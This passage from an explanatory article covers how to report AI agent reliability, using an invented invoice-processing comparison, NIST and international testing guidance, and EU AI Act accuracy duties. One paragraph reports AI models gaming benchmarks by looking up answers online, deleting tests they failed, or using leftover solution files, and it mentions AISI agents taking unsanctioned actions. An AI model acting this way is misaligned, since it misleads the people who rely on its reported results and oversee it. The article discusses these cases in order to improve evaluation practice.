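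The headline metric should suit the decision the report is meant to inform, and the tester should choose it before seeing any results. A second metric on a different scale helps readers who would misjudge the gap between systems from the first alone. Both metrics need uncertainty intervals. Severe failures need their own row, because a handful of them would be hard to notice in a total that includes hundreds of ordinary ones. Any overall figure depends on the mix of test conditions, so the report should state that mix. If a different mix would reverse the systems' ranking, the report should also give the mix at which they tie.

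### A filled-in report

Suppose the company with typed, scanned and handwritten invoices now tests agents A and B on 10,000 invoices of each type. All the details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which agent should process supplier invoices overnight, with nobody on duty |
| System A | Model A 4.1, scaffold 2.3, medium reasoning effort, developer's own API |
| System B | Model B 7.0, scaffold 1.8, medium reasoning effort, developer's own API |
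| Test dates | 1 to 14 September 2026 |
| Failure | A wrong or missing entry in the accounts after ten minutes, a broken payment rule, or any need for human help; automatic restarts are allowed |
| Exposure | One run is one invoice, and both agents processed the same 30,000 invoices once each, in random order |
| Headline metric | Share of runs that fail, chosen on 20 August 2026 |
| Second metric | MTBF in runs, for each type of invoice |
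| Condition mix | One third of each type |
| Headline result | A 3.7% (3.5% to 3.9%), B 3.0% (2.8% to 3.2%) |
| Difference | 0.7 points in B's favour (0.4 to 1.0) |
| Tie | The agents tie when about 26% of invoices are handwritten and the rest are split equally |
| Severe failures | Money paid twice or to the wrong supplier: A 3 (0.6 to 8.8), B 9 (4.1 to 17.1) |

The ranges are 95% intervals. Those for severe failures give the expected number in 30,000 runs.

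| Invoices | Runs per agent | A's failures | B's failures | A's failure rate | B's failure rate | A's MTBF | B's MTBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 10,000 | 10 | 300 | 0.1% (0.05% to 0.18%) | 3.0% (2.7% to 3.4%) | 1,000 | 33 |
| Scanned | 10,000 | 100 | 300 | 1.0% (0.8% to 1.2%) | 3.0% (2.7% to 3.4%) | 100 | 33 |
| Handwritten | 10,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 10.0% (9.4% to 10.6%) | 3.0% (2.7% to 3.4%) | 10 | 33 |
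| All | 30,000 | 1,110 | 900 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 27 | 33 |

The first row shows why the second metric is useful. On typed invoices, A leads by only 2.9 points but goes 30 times as long between failures.

The intervals treat the invoices as independent, so the tester should also say how many suppliers sent them.

The tables support this two-sentence summary:

> On equal numbers of typed, scanned and handwritten invoices, B failed in 3.0% of runs and A in 3.7%. But A failed less often on typed and scanned invoices, so it would probably fail less often overall at a company where less than about a quarter of invoices are handwritten.

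These figures don't support the claim that A is eleven times as reliable as B. A salesperson could get that number by averaging A's three MTBFs, which gives 370 runs, and dividing by B's 33, but A failed more often than B in this test.

A had only a third as many severe failures as B, which complicates the decision, although two equally safe agents would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven. If a severe failure costs more than 36 times as much as an ordinary one, A is cheaper on these counts, even with equal numbers of each type. A company that pays large invoices should therefore run a longer test before choosing B.

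### Guidance from NIST and its counterparts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is voluntary and is for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems.

NIST's draft best practices cover much of the page above. Under the draft, testers should first document what they want to measure and how they will use the results (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). They should also give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. According to Princeton University, the draft also suggests publishing results for individual test items as well as totals.

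The Princeton researchers mainly recommend that NIST make reliability a theme of the whole guide instead of an optional extra. They want repeated runs of each task to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mostly as a trade-off between cost and precision. They also ask NIST to recommend reporting worst cases and the severity of failures.

Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the US, the UK, Japan and the European Union, gave similar advice in *Best Practice* (2026). They consider summary figures insufficient on their own and tell testers to keep full logs and record the model version, provider, settings and code version. They leave tests of agents largely to other documents but note that many of the same practices apply to such tests.

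Few reports state which tasks their figures describe. NIST AI 800-3 (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which covers the larger population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy needs a wider interval, so a difference between two models can be significant on the benchmark but not on similar questions in general. The invoice report should state that its intervals are for future invoices of the same types.

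NIST also used a statistical model to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each of 22 language models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the language models. A tester who divides tasks into "easy" and "hard" conditions by human judgement should check that the systems fail more often on the hard ones.

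### The duty to declare accuracy in the EU

Paragraph 3 of *Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk AI system to include its levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics. Article 15 does not mention the number of runs, results for separate conditions, or intervals.

Under that wording, the developer of a high-risk system with A's results could apparently declare "accuracy 96.3%, measured as the share of correct runs" and leave out the 10% failure rate on one type of input. *Recital 74* in the Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, discourages this by urging developers to describe performance clearly and without misleading statements, but a recital only helps to interpret a law and creates no duty of its own. Developers must also describe their accuracy metrics in the technical documentation, as appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness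 and Cybersecurity* explains.

Paragraph 1 may matter more. It requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and a developer can hardly demonstrate that by testing one version once. The obvious evidence would be a new count of runs and failures after each major update. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so more detailed expectations could follow.

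These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force that July postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. The invoice agents would probably fall outside both groups.

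### What a robotics lab published

Kress-Gazit and colleagues print a completed report, which the official documents don't. It compares two policies for a two-armed robot that has to put an energy bar on a tray. The evaluator, who didn't know which policy was running, tested each one twice from each of ten starting positions. Policy A succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and policy B in 14 of 20, and the researchers conclude that they can't say which is better.

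The list of failures is more informative than the totals. In six of its seven failures, A either didn't grasp the bar or dropped it too early. B picked up the bar in all 20 runs, and in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else.

The paper doesn't report pass^2, the share of positions from which a policy succeeded twice, but a reader can calculate it because the paper lists the positions at which each policy failed. A succeeded twice from only five of the ten positions, while B succeeded twice from seven and failed twice from the other three. Their single-run success rates are 65% and 70%, but their pass^2 figures are 50% and 70%. Ten positions are too few to prove that B is more consistent, but the gap is a good reason to test more.

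The reliability figure in this example also depends heavily on how the researchers defined failure. They did not count collisions with other objects as failures, so a run in which the robot knocked something over could still count as a success. A buyer whose robot will work near glassware would also need the number of collisions.

| | Runs | Conditions | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI 800-2 draft | Discusses runs per task as a trade-off between cost and precision | Warns that prompt format and environment can shift results | Confidence intervals or standard errors |
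| International network | Several runs per task, with the number documented | Prompts, settings, provider and safeguards | Standard errors or intervals |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Kress-Gazit and colleagues | Number of runs under each condition | Starting positions, timing and similarity to the training data | Intervals, bounds or probability distributions |

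Readers can also use the three column headings to check a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. If a card gives a success rate without the number of tasks and runs, readers can't calculate an interval for it. They can reasonably expect Anthropic in particular to report these numbers, since its *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) promoted Miller's recommendations on error bars.

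### Choosing the metric after seeing the results

In the invoice test, A's developer could truthfully advertise the number of conditions won, and B's could truthfully advertise the average success rate. A customer who saw only one advertisement could not tell from it that anything was missing.

Having many measures to choose from also makes it easier to find a difference that is due to chance. Suppose two agents are equally reliable and a tester compares them on 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The chance that at least one measure shows a significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real measures overlap, so the actual risk would be lower, but still well above 5%.

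Developers can also overstate reliability by reporting the score of whichever setting did best. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts on the same 200 tasks, and all ten have a true success rate of 80%. If chance affects each prompt independently, the best score will be about 84% on average. The overstatement is smaller if the prompts tend to succeed on the same tasks.

The network calls tuning a system on the data used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of testing. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping the rest for a single final test. With 200 tasks, that leaves about 50 for the final test, which is enough to measure an 80% success rate only to within about 11 points. Testing a highly reliable system will require keeping back far more tasks.

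The best way to avoid choosing a metric late is to preregister the test, which means fixing the plan before collecting data. The network recommends drafting and approving the report itself before anyone sets up the model for testing. In the invoice report, the date next to the headline metric is meant to show that the company chose the metric before testing, but a reader can check this only if the company published the plan or gave it to someone else that day.

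Preregistration can't cover failures that nobody expected. AISI drew up its list of unsanctioned actions after its agents had taken them, and it would have been a mistake to leave those actions out because they weren't in the plan. Testers can add such findings under a separate heading and state when and why they added them.

### Improving the number without improving the system

Once customers compare systems by one published figure, developers have a reason to improve that figure in whatever way is easiest. California's miles-per-disengagement figure, for example, gave companies an incentive to test on easy roads. AI models can also find shortcuts themselves. The network's examples include models that searched for benchmark answers online, removed the tests they were failing, or found solution files left in the test environment.

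A less obvious route is to hand difficult work back. Suppose A's developer trains it to return 2,000 of the 10,000 handwritten invoices to a person, including 800 of the 1,000 it would have got wrong. A then fails on 200 of the 8,000 it still completes, or 2.5%, which is better than B's 3%. This may be a real improvement for a company with staff on duty. But the company in the example has nobody there at night, so 2,200 invoices would be left unprocessed or processed incorrectly, instead of 1,000. Because the report's definition counts any need for human help as a failure, A's published failure rate on handwritten invoices would rise to 22%.

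Keeping the test tasks secret helps with some of these problems. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new NIST programme that tests models on data they could not have seen, starting with models that process both images and text. Secret tasks make it harder for models to memorise answers, but they wouldn't stop A from handing back difficult invoices. For that, the report needs a table that lists every started run as a success, a failure or a handover.

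### Are full tables worth the cost?

The main objection to detailed reports is that they take time and money to produce, and most people read only the headline. This objection has some merit. When Larrick and Soll showed people gallons per 100 miles next to MPG, more than a third still chose the option that saved less fuel, and 20 more numbers would probably not have helped them.

But most of the work is running the tests, which the tester has to do for the headline figure anyway. The invoice example uses six failure counts and six run counts, all already in the log. Standard formats can reduce the remaining work. In a draft on AI documentation, NIST reports strong indications from industry that such formats would save writers and readers time and effort.

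Missing details can also make results hard to reproduce. *Lessons from the Trenches* (2024) reports frequent difficulty reproducing published results for language models, which was part of the reason for building a shared software library for running benchmarks.

A table can be useful even if few people read it. Four people independently noticed the mistake in Princeton's first formula for outcome consistency, and everyone who uses the corrected scores benefits from their work. Developers also have a good reason to choose a fair headline figure if they know that a rival or a journalist can recalculate it.

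The sensible compromise is to report one headline figure with its interval and condition mix, and link to the counts. The headline should usually be a failure rate, because a buyer can multiply it by the expected number of runs. If a test covers 40 conditions, the page can show the total, the worst few conditions and any in which the systems' ranking changes, with the rest in a file. A tester with little money should test fewer conditions before leaving out the counts or the definition of failure, because a reader can't reconstruct those later.
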